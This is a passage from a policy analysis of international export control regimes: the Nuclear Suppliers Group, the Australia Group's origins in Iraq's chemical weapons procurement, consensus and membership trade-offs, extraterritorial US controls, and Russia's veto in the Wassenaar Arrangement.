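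In 2016 the United States pressed hard to get India into the group before President Obama left office. According to Hibbs, it may have worn down nearly all the opposition except China's. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, tried to ease another concern by securing India's agreement in principle not to block Pakistan from joining later. China still refused and increasingly insisted that India first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which would mean giving up its arsenal.

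China also had reasons unrelated to the treaty for not supporting India. By 2015 it had said it would not support India while the United States kept China out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a separate group that limits missile exports. Washington refused to admit China because of alleged missile-related exports to North Korea and Pakistan. Some participants and Indian diplomats thought China also wanted to deny India a credential for its campaign for a permanent seat on the Security Council. India may also eventually compete with China as an exporter of reactors.

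India's record with other supplier regimes supports the view that China is the main obstacle to its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it is still seeking. Between 2016 and 2018 India joined the missile group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, none of which has China as a member. Slovakia restated its support for India's membership in a June 2026 joint statement with India, quoted in India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, but this changes little while China objects.

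### The group since Russia invaded Ukraine

The group makes all its decisions by consensus, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two of its members at war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that the war had "severely impacted" the group, although members still held that year's plenary in person. According to the European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* (2023), rising tensions had made it difficult to amend the guidelines and control lists by mid-2023.

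The group's members have nonetheless amended the lists several times. Francisco Tropepi, speaking for the group's chair at a treaty review conference in May 2026, said the group had adopted changes to both lists following its 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). In 2024 the members also finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and decided that the rules they had examined needed no change. Tropepi was presenting the group to outsiders and had no reason to list failed proposals. His account shows that technical work continues, but not that members can still settle political disputes.

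The July 2025 plenary in Cape Town marked the group's fiftieth anniversary. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, reports that members reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines and exchanged views on the "current global geopolitical environment". The four-paragraph statement does not mention Russia, Ukraine or any application for membership.

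The war may have harmed information sharing more than it harmed the control lists. Even before the war, a government that refused an export licence and reported it to the group was telling every other member, including Russia and China, which buyer it suspected. Governments that see Russia as a military threat are probably more careful now about what they share. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation counts information sharing among the group's long-term challenges, along with admitting new members and disagreements over what the guidelines mean.

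The group has admitted no new members since Serbia in 2013. More states now follow its guidelines without joining, and members held a seminar at the Cape Town plenary for African governments that were applying the guidelines or considering doing so. These governments can adopt the control lists without an invitation, and China and Russia cannot veto their decision.

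## The Australia Group: aligning licences among like-minded states

In March 1984 the United Nations sent four specialists to check Iran's claims that Iraq was attacking it with chemical weapons. In Iran, they examined casualties and bombs, and took liquid from an unexploded bomb. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified the liquid as mustard gas. The laboratories also found the nerve agent tabun in a second sample, which a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had collected after a later attack.

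The Australia Group traces its origin to this mission's findings about Iraq's weapons and where Iraq bought the ingredients, but the mission's report was narrower. In the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), the four specialists unanimously concluded that the areas they inspected had been attacked with chemical bombs. Their conclusions did not name Iraq or discuss where the ingredients had come from. Two months later, SIPRI's *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq–Iran War* (1984) still described it as uncertain whether Iraq had made its supplies or obtained them abroad. The evidence linking Iraq's weapons to foreign suppliers must therefore have come from elsewhere, and UN inspectors supplied many of the details after 1991.

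### What Iraq bought

Iraq's chemical weapons programme bought about 95 per cent of its precursors abroad, according to UNMOVIC, a UN inspection body (*Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes*, 2005). Precursors are the chemicals used to make the final agent. In the early 1980s Iraq could make neither the precursors nor the processing equipment (United Nations, 2006), so the programme dealt with foreign suppliers under the name of a state pesticide establishment.

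A pesticide maker had a believable reason to order chemicals and processing equipment in bulk. Some precursors also had other uses. IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025), a commentary from an Indian research institute, notes that the textile industry relied heavily on one ingredient of mustard gas.

The inspectors counted more than 200 foreign suppliers who supplied Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. Only some of them knew what their goods were for. Foreign contractors designed most of the chemical production plants, but not as dedicated weapons plants. UNMOVIC deliberately left out the names of the supplier countries and companies, so its figures don't show how much each country sold. Brockmann (2025) writes in *The Australia Group at 40* that Iraq bought from several Western states. The governments that founded the group were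 therefore partly trying to control their own firms.

Much of the early trade was probably legal, because no international controls covered dual-use chemicals until the mid-1980s. Iraq could usually sign a contract with a supplier and let the supplier arrange the shipping.

### How a buyer could switch suppliers

Several governments began to require licences for some precursors in April 1984. Each chose which chemicals to control, and buyers soon tried to exploit the differences. A year later Australia proposed that these governments align their rules, and they met in Brussels in June 1985.

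Suppose that firms in countries A and B make the same precursor. Country A requires a licence for it and refuses an order because its officials doubt the buyer's claim that it is for pesticides. Country B does not control the chemical, so the buyer places the same order there and no official reviews it. Country A has lost a sale and delayed the weapons programme by perhaps a few weeks.

If all three countries adopt a common list, B must review the order too and may refuse it. The buyer can still try C, whose officials might believe the pesticide story because they don't know that A rejected the order. If members notify one another of refusals, C at least learns that A was suspicious. Under the no-undercut rule, C must also consult A before approving the sale, and so hears A's reasons.

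Members agreed in May 1989 to notify one another of refusals and added the no-undercut rule in 2002. For those thirteen years, C would have known about A's refusal but had no duty to ask about it. None of these measures helps if the buyer finds a supplier in a fourth country outside the group.

### The first lists and their effect on Iraq

The first common list was very short. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* credits it to an Australian named Mathews, whose duties between 1968 and 1978 included analysing chemical agents and their precursors. Members controlled the chemicals on this core list and put many more on a "warning list", for which controls were only suggested. The figures below come from the chronology in *Australia Group (AG)*, a page by NTI, an American non-profit organisation.

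| Date | Chemicals on the core list | Chemicals on the warning list |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | 5 | None yet |
| May 1986 | 5 | 35 |
| December 1988 | 9 | 44 |
| May 1989 | 9 | 50 |
| December 1990 | 13 | 50 |
| May 1991 | Members agree to control all 50 | |
| June 1992 | 54 controlled | |

For the first six years, members agreed to control only a minority of the chemicals that worried them. Japan placed controls on all 50 in 1989, but a buyer it refused could still try a member that controlled fewer. Members could take years to add even an obvious candidate to the core list. In March 1984 the Swiss laboratory thought the pungent smell of its mustard gas sample might come from thionyl chloride, a chemical used to make the gas. Members added thionyl chloride to the core list in December 1988, four months after the Iran–Iraq war ended.

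These partial controls still hurt Iraq, which later acknowledged that export controls had significantly affected its programmes in the late 1980s. The chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, and the biological programme failed to buy fermenters for a dedicated weapons plant. Iraq's account is better evidence than most of the CoCom estimates because it comes from the target rather than from officials defending their own controls. But Iraq had some reason to make its programmes look weaker to the inspectors, so its account may overstate the effect.

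Iraq responded by moving most of its buying to companies in countries that had no controls or did not fully apply them. It also used brokers in third countries, who obtained false certificates naming a buyer outside Iraq. Freight handlers moved the goods in stages to a neighbouring country, where an Iraqi shipping company collected them. Iraq bought more than 1,000 tons of precursors through such arrangements. One supplier accepted a false certificate and sold Iraq several hundred tons of a key precursor.

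UNMOVIC reported that the longer chain of brokers, banks and shippers made these purchases significantly more expensive. But the controls took effect too late to change the war much. Iraq said its chemical weapons had achieved their main purpose and significantly affected the outcome.

### Rabta, biological weapons and terrorism

Controlling the sale of chemical ingredients does not stop a country from buying a plant to process them. In the late 1980s it emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Brockmann credits this affair with significantly strengthening export controls. Members adopted a warning list for chemical equipment in December 1989 and agreed on controls two years later. They had already discussed an equipment list in April 1988, so Rabta may have sped up the work more than it inspired it.

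Members adopted guidelines on biological weapons in June 1990 and extended their controls to biological agents and equipment over the next two years. The group cites evidence that dual-use materials were reaching biological programmes. IDSA more specifically attributes the step to UN inspectors' discovery of Iraq's biological weapons programme, but this is unlikely to have been the original cause, because the inspectors entered Iraq only in 1991 and Iraq did not admit to parts of the offensive programme until 1995. Those admissions later contributed to a revision of the biological lists in October 1995.

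Iraq's biological programme also showed that a longer control list could not stop a state from diverting equipment after it was sold. When the programme could not import equipment for a weapons plant, it took most of what it needed from facilities that had bought theirs for legitimate purposes. It also used a plant that a foreign contractor had built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine. An official who had licensed that plant for export might have judged its stated use correctly and still have helped the weapons programme.

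The attacks of 11 September 2001 turned members' attention to terrorists, who might need much less equipment than a state. In June 2002 members lowered the threshold for controlling fermenters from 100 litres to 20. They also adopted the catch-all control and extended licensing to know-how sent by email, phone or fax. A firm might now need permission to fax a foreign customer instructions for growing bacteria, even if it shipped no equipment.

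A 2018 attack in Britain with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents, revealed another gap. Members discussed the agents that June but did not add their precursors to the list until February 2020. NTI says in one place that members now control "over 60" precursors and in another that they control "over 89". The lower figure is probably out of date.

### From fifteen founders to 42 states

Accounts of the group's founding differ slightly. The Australia Group counts 15 countries and the European Commission at the first meeting. Brockmann gives the same number of countries but adds that the group had 17 member states by the end of 1985. A table arranged by year of joining, such as the one in the World Trade Organization's *International export regulations and controls*, therefore makes the two later members look like founders. Writers put today's membership at 42 or 43, depending on whether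 they count the European Union.

Three more European states joined by 1990. Nine followed between 1991 and 1995, including Argentina and five former Warsaw Pact members. South Korea became the thirtieth member state in 1996, and ten more joined between 2000 and 2007. Since then the group has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018.

The slowdown came even though UN Security Council Resolution 1540 led many more countries to introduce export controls after 2004. One likely reason is that the group had already taken in most of the easy candidates. Five of the ten states that joined between 2000 and 2007 came in together, so that every member of the European Union at the time belonged. The remaining candidates were more varied, and the Arms Control Association reports that every member weighs whether it is willing to share intelligence with an applicant.

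A state that wants to join first sends the chair an expression of interest. Members consider it under a silence procedure, so it passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This step saves the state from preparing a long application that has no chance. If nobody objects, the state submits details of its export laws and policies, answers questions from members and waits for a decision by consensus.

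A candidate for membership must make, export or tranship listed items and be in good standing under the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. It must also control every item on the group's lists, punish violations and protect confidential information that other members share. The Australia Group expects a candidate to meet all of its criteria, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group only weighs its admission factors.

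### Adherents and other users of the lists

Since 2014, a state has also been able to become an adherent by notifying the chair. Members do not vote on the notification or check whether the state keeps its commitments. Kazakhstan did so in 2015 and was the only adherent for ten years. Albania followed in May 2025 and Montenegro later that year, so there were three adherents by the June 2026 plenary (Australia Group, 2026).

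Other states have announced plans to adhere but have not become formal adherents. Israel announced its plans in 2005, before the procedure for formal adherence existed. Chile announced its plans in 2022 but had not sent a formal notification by mid-2025.

Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership, and that others believe the weapons treaties already require enough of them. Kazakhstan has received briefings, invitations and offers of help, but the group's website does not list the benefits a new adherent could expect. Adherence also does not automatically lead to membership.

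A state can use the lists without declaring adherence. Singapore and the Philippines have adopted them, and most of the countries that introduced export controls after Resolution 1540 use some version of them. Many copied the European Union's dual-use list, which incorporates those of the Australia Group and the other regimes. The number of adherents therefore greatly understates how widely the lists have spread, and is a better guide to how few governments want a formal tie to the group.

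### Iran and Syria

Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* names entities in China, India and Russia among Iran's main suppliers of precursors and expertise. Most of its evidence comes from American sanctions since the late 1990s. Sanctions cover only suppliers the United States caught and chose to punish, so the list may miss some in friendlier countries. Still, it fits the pattern of the late 1980s, when Iraq's buyers turned to countries outside the Australia Group. India has since joined the group, but China and Russia have not.

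The National Academies listed Syria among the group's official targets in 1991, and in 2012 members stressed the need to scrutinize carefully any goods entering or leaving the country. Syria nevertheless built up a chemical arsenal. In May 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them, reported a significant discovery of munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former Syrian government had never declared.

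The arsenal shows that controls did not stop Syria, but it does not by itself show which suppliers or routes were responsible. In their 2025 and 2026 plenary statements, members discuss the destruction of Syria's weapons but not where the ingredients came from. Judging the group's licensing would require knowing which ingredients members' firms sold, and which ones Syria bought before the lists covered them.

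### The complaint that the group is a cartel

Developing countries have long objected that a few rich suppliers decide in private which chemicals and equipment everyone else may buy. Many belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members argue that they have already made binding promises not to acquire chemical or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also promises them the "fullest possible" exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. These members see further licensing by a self-selected group as a breach of that bargain.

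The dispute sharpened during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. Non-aligned states argued that its article on economic and technical development would rule out barriers to the chemical trade. In August 1992 the group's members promised to review their controls, aiming to remove them for states that fully complied with the new treaty. But they kept the controls, and in 1996 they called effective export controls an essential means of meeting their treaty obligations. According to *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, a post on The Trench by the researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, many developing countries came to see the group's work during the 1990s and 2000s as incompatible with disarmament.

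The group replies in *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* that licensing is how its members carry out the convention. Article I forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, and Article VI requires them to ensure that nobody transfers toxic chemicals or precursors for that purpose. A government can hardly ensure that without examining some exports. Members also say they refuse a sale only when they have a particular concern about diversion, and they publish their lists so that any exporter can read them.

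This reply is convincing on whether the treaty permits export licensing. Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 but kept undeclared munitions, also shows why suppliers might not accept a treaty promise as sufficient. But the reply does not address the complaint about who makes the rules. A country outside the group has to live with lists it had no part in writing, and if members reject its application, others may take this as an accusation that it wants the weapons.

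Figures on refused licences would help show how much legitimate trade the controls obstruct, but members keep their refusals confidential, partly to protect intelligence and commercial information. Outsiders therefore cannot easily test either side's claims.

Resolution 1540 eased the argument for a while, but China has revived it through three UN General Assembly resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, the latest in December 2024. All 42 member states voted against them or abstained, with India abstaining each time. Kazakhstan, then the group's only adherent, voted for all three. Brockmann thinks the resolutions won wide support partly because they drew on grievances about other issues, including unilateral sanctions.

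### What Russia's and China's absence has preserved

The Australia Group is the only one of the four main export control regimes that does not include Russia. Its members can therefore share suspicions about Russian buyers without a Russian delegate present, and Russia cannot block changes to the lists. They have also issued statements that regimes including Russia could hardly have agreed on. In 2025 and 2026, they named Russia alongside Iran and North Korea as a proliferation concern. The Australia Group (2025) also condemned the use of riot control agents as a weapon against Ukraine, a member, and urged all states to control exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent allegedly used there.

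Australia's permanent chairmanship has also helped. Its foreign ministry runs the secretariat, and the chair can issue a statement after each plenary without negotiating every sentence. Members of other regimes have sometimes struggled to find a volunteer for the chair or to agree on a candidate. But the arrangement places much of the cost on one government and may tempt the others to leave the work to it.

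Shared political views have not made the group especially ambitious. Brockmann finds that it has been the most consistent of the regimes at agreeing on changes to its lists but has made no major reform in ten years. Russia's absence removes one likely source of vetoes, but members still face delays because they need consensus, meet only once or twice a year and have commercial reasons to hesitate over new technologies.

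Russia and China control some of the items on the group's lists under their own laws, but in 2021 the Arms Control Association found that neither controlled all of them. The group has tried to narrow this gap by briefing China in 2012–13 and inviting it to the 2015 plenary in Perth as a dialogue partner. Such contacts may persuade China to control more items, but they do not bring it into the confidential exchange of refusals. So if a German official turns down an order for a precursor and the buyer then goes to a Chinese firm, the Chinese licensing office need not consult Germany and may never learn of the refusal.

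## How supplier groups widen and what each new vote costs

CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group all began with a few governments and admitted others later. Each new member brought its exporters under the common rules, but it could also block later decisions because the groups worked by consensus. Founders considering whether to admit another supplier therefore have to weigh the sales they could bring under control against the decisions the new member might block.

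Many international organisations start much smaller than their designers eventually want them to be. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that this can be a rational strategy. Founders who want strict rules begin with the states that also want them, and admit others as they become willing to accept the rules.

Gilligan (2004), a critic of the argument, illustrates it in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* with eleven states voting on a single pollution limit. If all eleven join and the median member decides, the sixth most cooperative state gets the limit it wants. If only the five most cooperative states join, the third most cooperative gets its preferred limit, which is stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume a two-thirds majority instead. Gilligan says this makes no difference to the main point,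 but the consensus rule that supplier regimes mostly use does.

### Five states and a consensus rule

In this invented example, five states make a machine tool that a rival wants. Strictness runs from 0 (no controls) to 10 (a complete embargo). The figures below give the strictness each state prefers and the strictest rule it would accept to be a member.

| State | Preferred strictness | Strictest rule it would accept |
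|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 8 |
| E | 3 | 6 |

If all five negotiate together, E can block any rule above 6. The final rule may well be below 6, because E prefers 3 and the others need its consent to adopt any rule.

If A, B and C start alone, they can agree on a rule as strict as 9. Suppose they settle on 8 and then invite D, which would prefer 5 but accepts 8 and joins. Once inside, D can propose cutting the rule to 5, but A objects and the rule stays at 8. E stays out because it accepts nothing stricter than 6. Its objection keeps only E out, whereas in a first negotiation among all five it could have left everyone without a rule. If E's limit later rises to 8, all five states will be members under a stricter rule than they could have agreed on at the start.

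D's vote limits what the other members can do at the next decision. Before D joined, A, B and C could have raised the rule from 8 to 9. Now they can't, because D won't go above 8. D cannot loosen the existing rule, but it can stop the others from tightening it. This matters for machine tools and chips because they keep improving, so a control list that members cannot update covers less and less of what a buyer wants. It might not matter much for a technology that hardly changes.

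### Where the argument breaks down

Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off depends on every member following the same policy. In his own model, a state proposes an agreement that sets a separate policy for each state it invites. E could then promise 6 while the others kept to 8, and leaving E out would only lose the group E's contribution. The founders of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, invited states widely, and its early members included very protectionist ones such as India. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals also let members' emissions differ.

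Supplier regimes fall between these models, because members share one list but can be stricter than it requires. CoCom came closest to a single policy because its members ruled jointly on exceptions, so the case for starting small probably fits it best. Admitting reluctant states does less harm to a looser regime, although they can still hold up changes to the shared list.

The five-state example also assumes that A, B and C lose little while they wait for the others. If E makes an equivalent tool, the rival can order from E, which then earns money by staying out. *Negotiating Free Trade*, a paper on trade talks, gives conditions under which it makes no difference to the leading country whether it bargains with the others all at once or one at a time. One condition is that an agreement among some countries doesn't affect those left out. A supplier regime fails this condition because outsiders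 may win any sale its members refuse. The order in which states join therefore matters, and starting small can help or hurt.

Founders may not be able to start with the most willing states. The United States needed France in the Nuclear Suppliers Group from the beginning, although France was the most reluctant of the seven founding members. Some states that joined later were willing but had almost nothing to export.

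Even a strict rule that nobody can vote down works only as far as members comply with it. As Gilligan points out, no international authority can make a state join an agreement or keep to it. In the example, D could stay in the group and quietly grant licences as if the rule were still 5. In 1957, Britain openly stopped applying CoCom's special list for China after failing to get it changed.

Finally, founders judge a newcomer when it joins, but it keeps its vote long afterwards. A state that accepted the rules in good faith may become hostile to the other members twenty years later. If expelling a member also requires consensus, that state can block its own expulsion.

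### Why outsiders join

In the example, E joins only if something makes it willing to give up more for membership. Access to technology can do this for a long time if members make something the outsider can't get elsewhere. The United States relied on this motive in the 1980s when it offered easier licensing to non-members with controls comparable to CoCom's. Such an offer becomes less attractive as other suppliers catch up.

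Pressure may also fade. Bown (2023) notes that CoCom's unanimity rule caused few problems at first, because Europe and Japan were recovering from the war and depended on American aid. CoCom's control list therefore mostly reflected American interests. By the 1980s the allies had leading technology manufacturers of their own, and the United States could no longer expect them to accept whatever list it wanted.

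Shared alarm can bring governments together faster than either of these. India's test and Iraq's chemical attacks each led to a first meeting within about 15 months. But alarm is less effective at keeping a group active. The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped holding full meetings less than two years after completing its guidelines.

Status seems to matter most to states that already have much of what membership offers. India can already buy civilian nuclear technology, so it probably wants membership partly to help set the rules and to be recognized as a responsible nuclear power.

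Many governments need only a control list, and they can copy one that specialists in other countries have spent years preparing, as many did with the Australia Group's after UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Copying a list doesn't give a government a vote in the group, so it can't block the group's decisions.

### Membership, adherence and extraterritorial control

A supplier group can extend its rules to more firms by admitting their governments or by encouraging those governments to follow the rules without joining. A powerful member can also try to control the firms directly.

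| | Membership | Adherence | Extraterritorial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Existing members, usually by consensus | The outside government | The government claiming control |
| Does the outside government get a vote? | Yes | No | No |
| Whose law applies to the exporter? | Its own country's | Its own country's | Another country's, sometimes against its own government's wishes |
| Main weakness | The newcomer can block decisions | The group may not check compliance | Foreign governments may resist, and firms may stop using the controlled technology |

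Membership is most worthwhile for a large supplier whose officials need to see the group's confidential records of refused exports. A transit country, or one with a small industry, might contribute nearly as much by following the group's rules without joining, and it would not get a veto. When an important supplier refuses both to join and to follow the rules, extraterritorial controls are tempting but also most likely to cause a quarrel.

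### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States had such a quarrel with its European allies over a pipeline from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia. European banks would lend the Soviet Union money, European firms would supply pipe and equipment, and the Soviet Union would export the gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration objected that the project would earn Moscow hard currency and make Europe depend on Soviet energy. European governments wanted the orders for their struggling industries and an alternative to Middle Eastern oil.

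The pipeline needed compressors to push the gas along, and many of the turbines that drove them used rotors designed by the American company General Electric. John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy bought rotors from General Electric and built turbines around them. Alsthom-Atlantique in France had a licence to make the rotors itself.

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible, and at the end of the month he stopped American firms from selling the Soviet Union oil and gas equipment. This cut off new rotors from the United States, but the European firms already had some, and Alsthom could make more.

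On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. It covered contracts they had already signed.

The European governments treated the order as an attack on their authority over companies in their own countries. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid John Brown and three other firms from complying. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. In September a Dutch court told another American-owned firm to honour a contract for seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union, and found that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale.

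Washington cut off American goods and technology to the firms that shipped equipment. Dresser France could be punished in France if it refused to deliver and in the United States if it delivered, and it went ahead with the delivery. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the East, but France denied joining any such agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline, and gas was reaching Western Europe in 1984.

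*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that American frustration with the allies' enforcement led to this kind of control, which caused political crises in American alliances. The pipeline ban was also poorly suited to its purpose, because many of the rotors were already in Europe and European governments were prepared to order firms to use them.

### The foreign direct product rule

The United States has had more success in applying its rules to foreign-made chips, because their makers still need American technology. One of its two methods is the "de minimis" rule, under which a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The Biden administration reduced that share to zero for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, so even a tiny American component can bring a machine under American control.

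The Foreign Direct Product Rule, which dates from 1959, can apply to a product with no American components because it concerns the technology and equipment used to make the product. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a Chinese company. The factory needs an American licence to ship the chip from Taiwan if it relied on American technology or software, or on machines derived from them, and if the rule covers that kind of chip or that buyer.

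The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the rule against Chinese technology firms (Vaughan and Feng 2022, *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*). The rule has more force than the pipeline ban because a modern chip factory needs a steady supply of tools, software and repairs. In 1982 France could order a firm to ship compressors it had already built, but a government that ordered a chipmaker to defy Washington today could not replace the American tools the company would lose.

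Even with the rule, the United States needs its allies. The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all control important stages of chip production, as the Washington think tank CSIS (2025) points out. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* (2023) reports that no other country supported the broad chip controls the United States announced in October 2022 when they were introduced. It recommended aligning the controls with those of other major producers, especially where foreign firms could replace American suppliers. Using the rule more often also gives foreign firms more reason to buy tools it doesn't cover.

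Washington can reduce this resentment by exempting governments that adopt similar controls. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Russia and Belarus of both American and foreign-made items covered by its rules, as Weinstein explained in testimony to a US congressional commission. It exempted partner countries from many of the requirements on foreign-made items if they introduced comparable restrictions. Firms in those countries still had to obey controls, but they dealt with their own governments' licensing officials.

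### What Russia's vote does in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. When it began in 1996, the great powers were no longer open rivals, and most members worried about states such as Iran and North Korea. The members admitted Russia, a major arms exporter, and did not name any country as a target. The Arrangement now has 42 members.

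According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members must have strict national export controls and belong to or follow the main agreements against the spread of weapons. These conditions cover a government's laws and treaty commitments, but they can't show whether it will still share the other members' aims decades later.

Wassenaar members share a control list and exchange information about exports, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. In CoCom, one member's objection was normally enough to stop a sale. Russia cannot block other Wassenaar members' sales, so its vote does less damage than it would have in CoCom. But members update the control list by consensus, so Russia can block changes to it.

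*Export Controls Beyond Security* reports that since 2022 Russia has frequently vetoed controls on technologies relevant to its military. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also describes obstruction, and says Russia has kept selling sensitive items to unstable destinations and has used information shared by other members for intelligence purposes. Much of the public evidence on the vetoes is second-hand. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) relies on a European Parliament research briefing, and the European Commission's January 2024 white paper cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

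Russia hasn't stopped every update. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports progress on the lists, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) says that members updated and improved them that year. The European Union later copied some of the 2025 changes into its own list, so they were real. That confirmation matters because a chair has little reason to publicize members' disputes. Russia seems to block selectively, which would leave members free to revise older entries while advanced chips and quantum computers stay off the list.

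Russia's veto in Wassenaar also limited EU export controls. EU exporters follow a common control list, and the Commission can add items only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the regimes or in treaties. If Russia blocked an item, the Commission had no obvious basis for adding it. A single EU government could still control the item under national law, but exporters in other member states might not need a licence.

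### Matching controls outside the consensus

To get around this, the Commission's white paper proposed that EU member states confirm among themselves that they were committed to controlling the blocked items, and that the Commission then add those items to the common list. The member states confirmed their commitment on 23 May 2025, sixteen months after the white paper. That September the Commission added a "500 series" of items that the regimes had not adopted by consensus, including quantum computers and very powerful chips.

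The member states accepted more commitments on 15 April 2026. The resulting update, published on 19 November, extends controls to less powerful AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The 2025 list covered chips with a Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The new one also covers data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, the score divided by the relevant area in square millimetres, meets the threshold of 5.92. A data-centre chip with a score of 3,000 and a relevant area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it needs a licence. With an area of 600 square millimetres, its density would be 5 and this entry would not apply.

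Sources describe the legal basis of these additions differently. The National Law Review says the new commitments were made outside the regimes' consensus decisions, whereas The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* says that EU member states accepted them within the Wassenaar Arrangement. Both may be right, because EU law requires a commitment connected to a regime, and the member states seem to have made one without waiting for Russia and the other regime members to agree.

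The United States did something similar in September 2024, when it imposed new controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other advanced equipment. It waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The waiver gave other governments a reason to match the American rules, and it needed no vote in Wassenaar.

These arrangements are closer to Gilligan's model than to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's. The Wassenaar list remains the minimum for all members, including Russia, and governments that want stricter controls add their own. This doesn't require expelling Russia, although some have proposed doing so under the name "Wassenaar minus one".

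Wolf and Weinstein (2022) argued that the existing regimes could not handle current security and human rights problems, and that the wide response to Russia's invasion was a chance for a core group of "techno-democracies" to form a new organisation. Vaughan and Feng doubted that such a group could win as much support as CoCom or impose controls as strict, since America's allies trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union, and many feel less directly threatened by China.

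Their doubt also applies to matching controls. Russia's veto is only one reason Wassenaar has not produced a common policy on China. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the Arrangement was built around non-proliferation and conventional weapons, and its members have never agreed to target China. If Russia left, the other members would still have to decide whether to do so.

Governments also take time to match each other's controls, and some are slower than others. Washington can put some controls into effect as soon as it publishes them. CEPA's *Export Controls* explains that the EU needs agreement among 27 governments that regard export control as a national responsibility. In the meantime, a buyer can place orders wherever the rules haven't yet changed.

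Members of a regime tell each other when they refuse a licence, but countries that only match their control lists do not automatically do so. If a Dutch official refuses to license a machine that is on the EU's list but not on Wassenaar's, Japanese officials may not hear of it unless the two governments have arranged to share such information. They could share it without telling Russia, which is a Wassenaar member and would see any refusal reported there.

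## How much leakage a regime can bear

All three older regimes leaked for years while they were working, so a leak doesn't by itself prove that a control has failed. It matters to the extent that it defeats the regime's aim. For a regime that aims at denial, the measure is how much sooner the target gets what it wanted, and for one that aims at verification, it is whether the goods outside inspection are enough to do what the inspectors are there to detect. These two measures work for any of the regimes, whereas tons of chemicals can't usefully be compared with numbers of computer licences.

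### Leaks that members allowed and leaks they failed to stop

Members permit some leakage by knowingly letting a sale go ahead, either as an exception or because they decided to leave the item off the list. The rest is leakage they tried and failed to stop, or never noticed.

Unlisted goods can be hard to classify. Pakistan got its inverters through a gap that the nuclear suppliers knew about but, according to Stewart, never seriously discussed closing in the 1970s. The table lists the inverters as unstopped leakage because Britain and others tried to block the sales once they noticed them.

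| Regime | Main unstopped route | What members permitted | How long a response took | Harm done | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Soviet intelligence services and front companies | More than a thousand exceptions a year in the 1970s | About six years from the first software work on the Toshiba and Kongsberg machines (1982) to American penalties (1988) | By the Pentagon's estimate, the Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years to 4–6 | *Hard Then, Harder Now*; Office of Technology Assessment; Galeev and Sastry; Marks |
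| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Dual-use parts that no common list covered | Sales for reactor safety and under old contracts; since 2008, sales to India | 14 to 16 years from Britain's discovery of Pakistan's inverter purchases to a dual-use list (1992) | Pakistan had working centrifuges as early as 1978 | Stewart; National Security Archive; Hibbs |
| Australia Group | Brokers, and suppliers in countries with weak controls or none | Until 1991, sales of warning-list chemicals that members had not agreed to control | 15 months from the UN's finding (March 1984) to a first meeting; seven years to agree controls on all 50 chemicals | Iraq said its chemical weapons significantly affected the outcome of its war with Iran | Australia Group; NTI; UNMOVIC |

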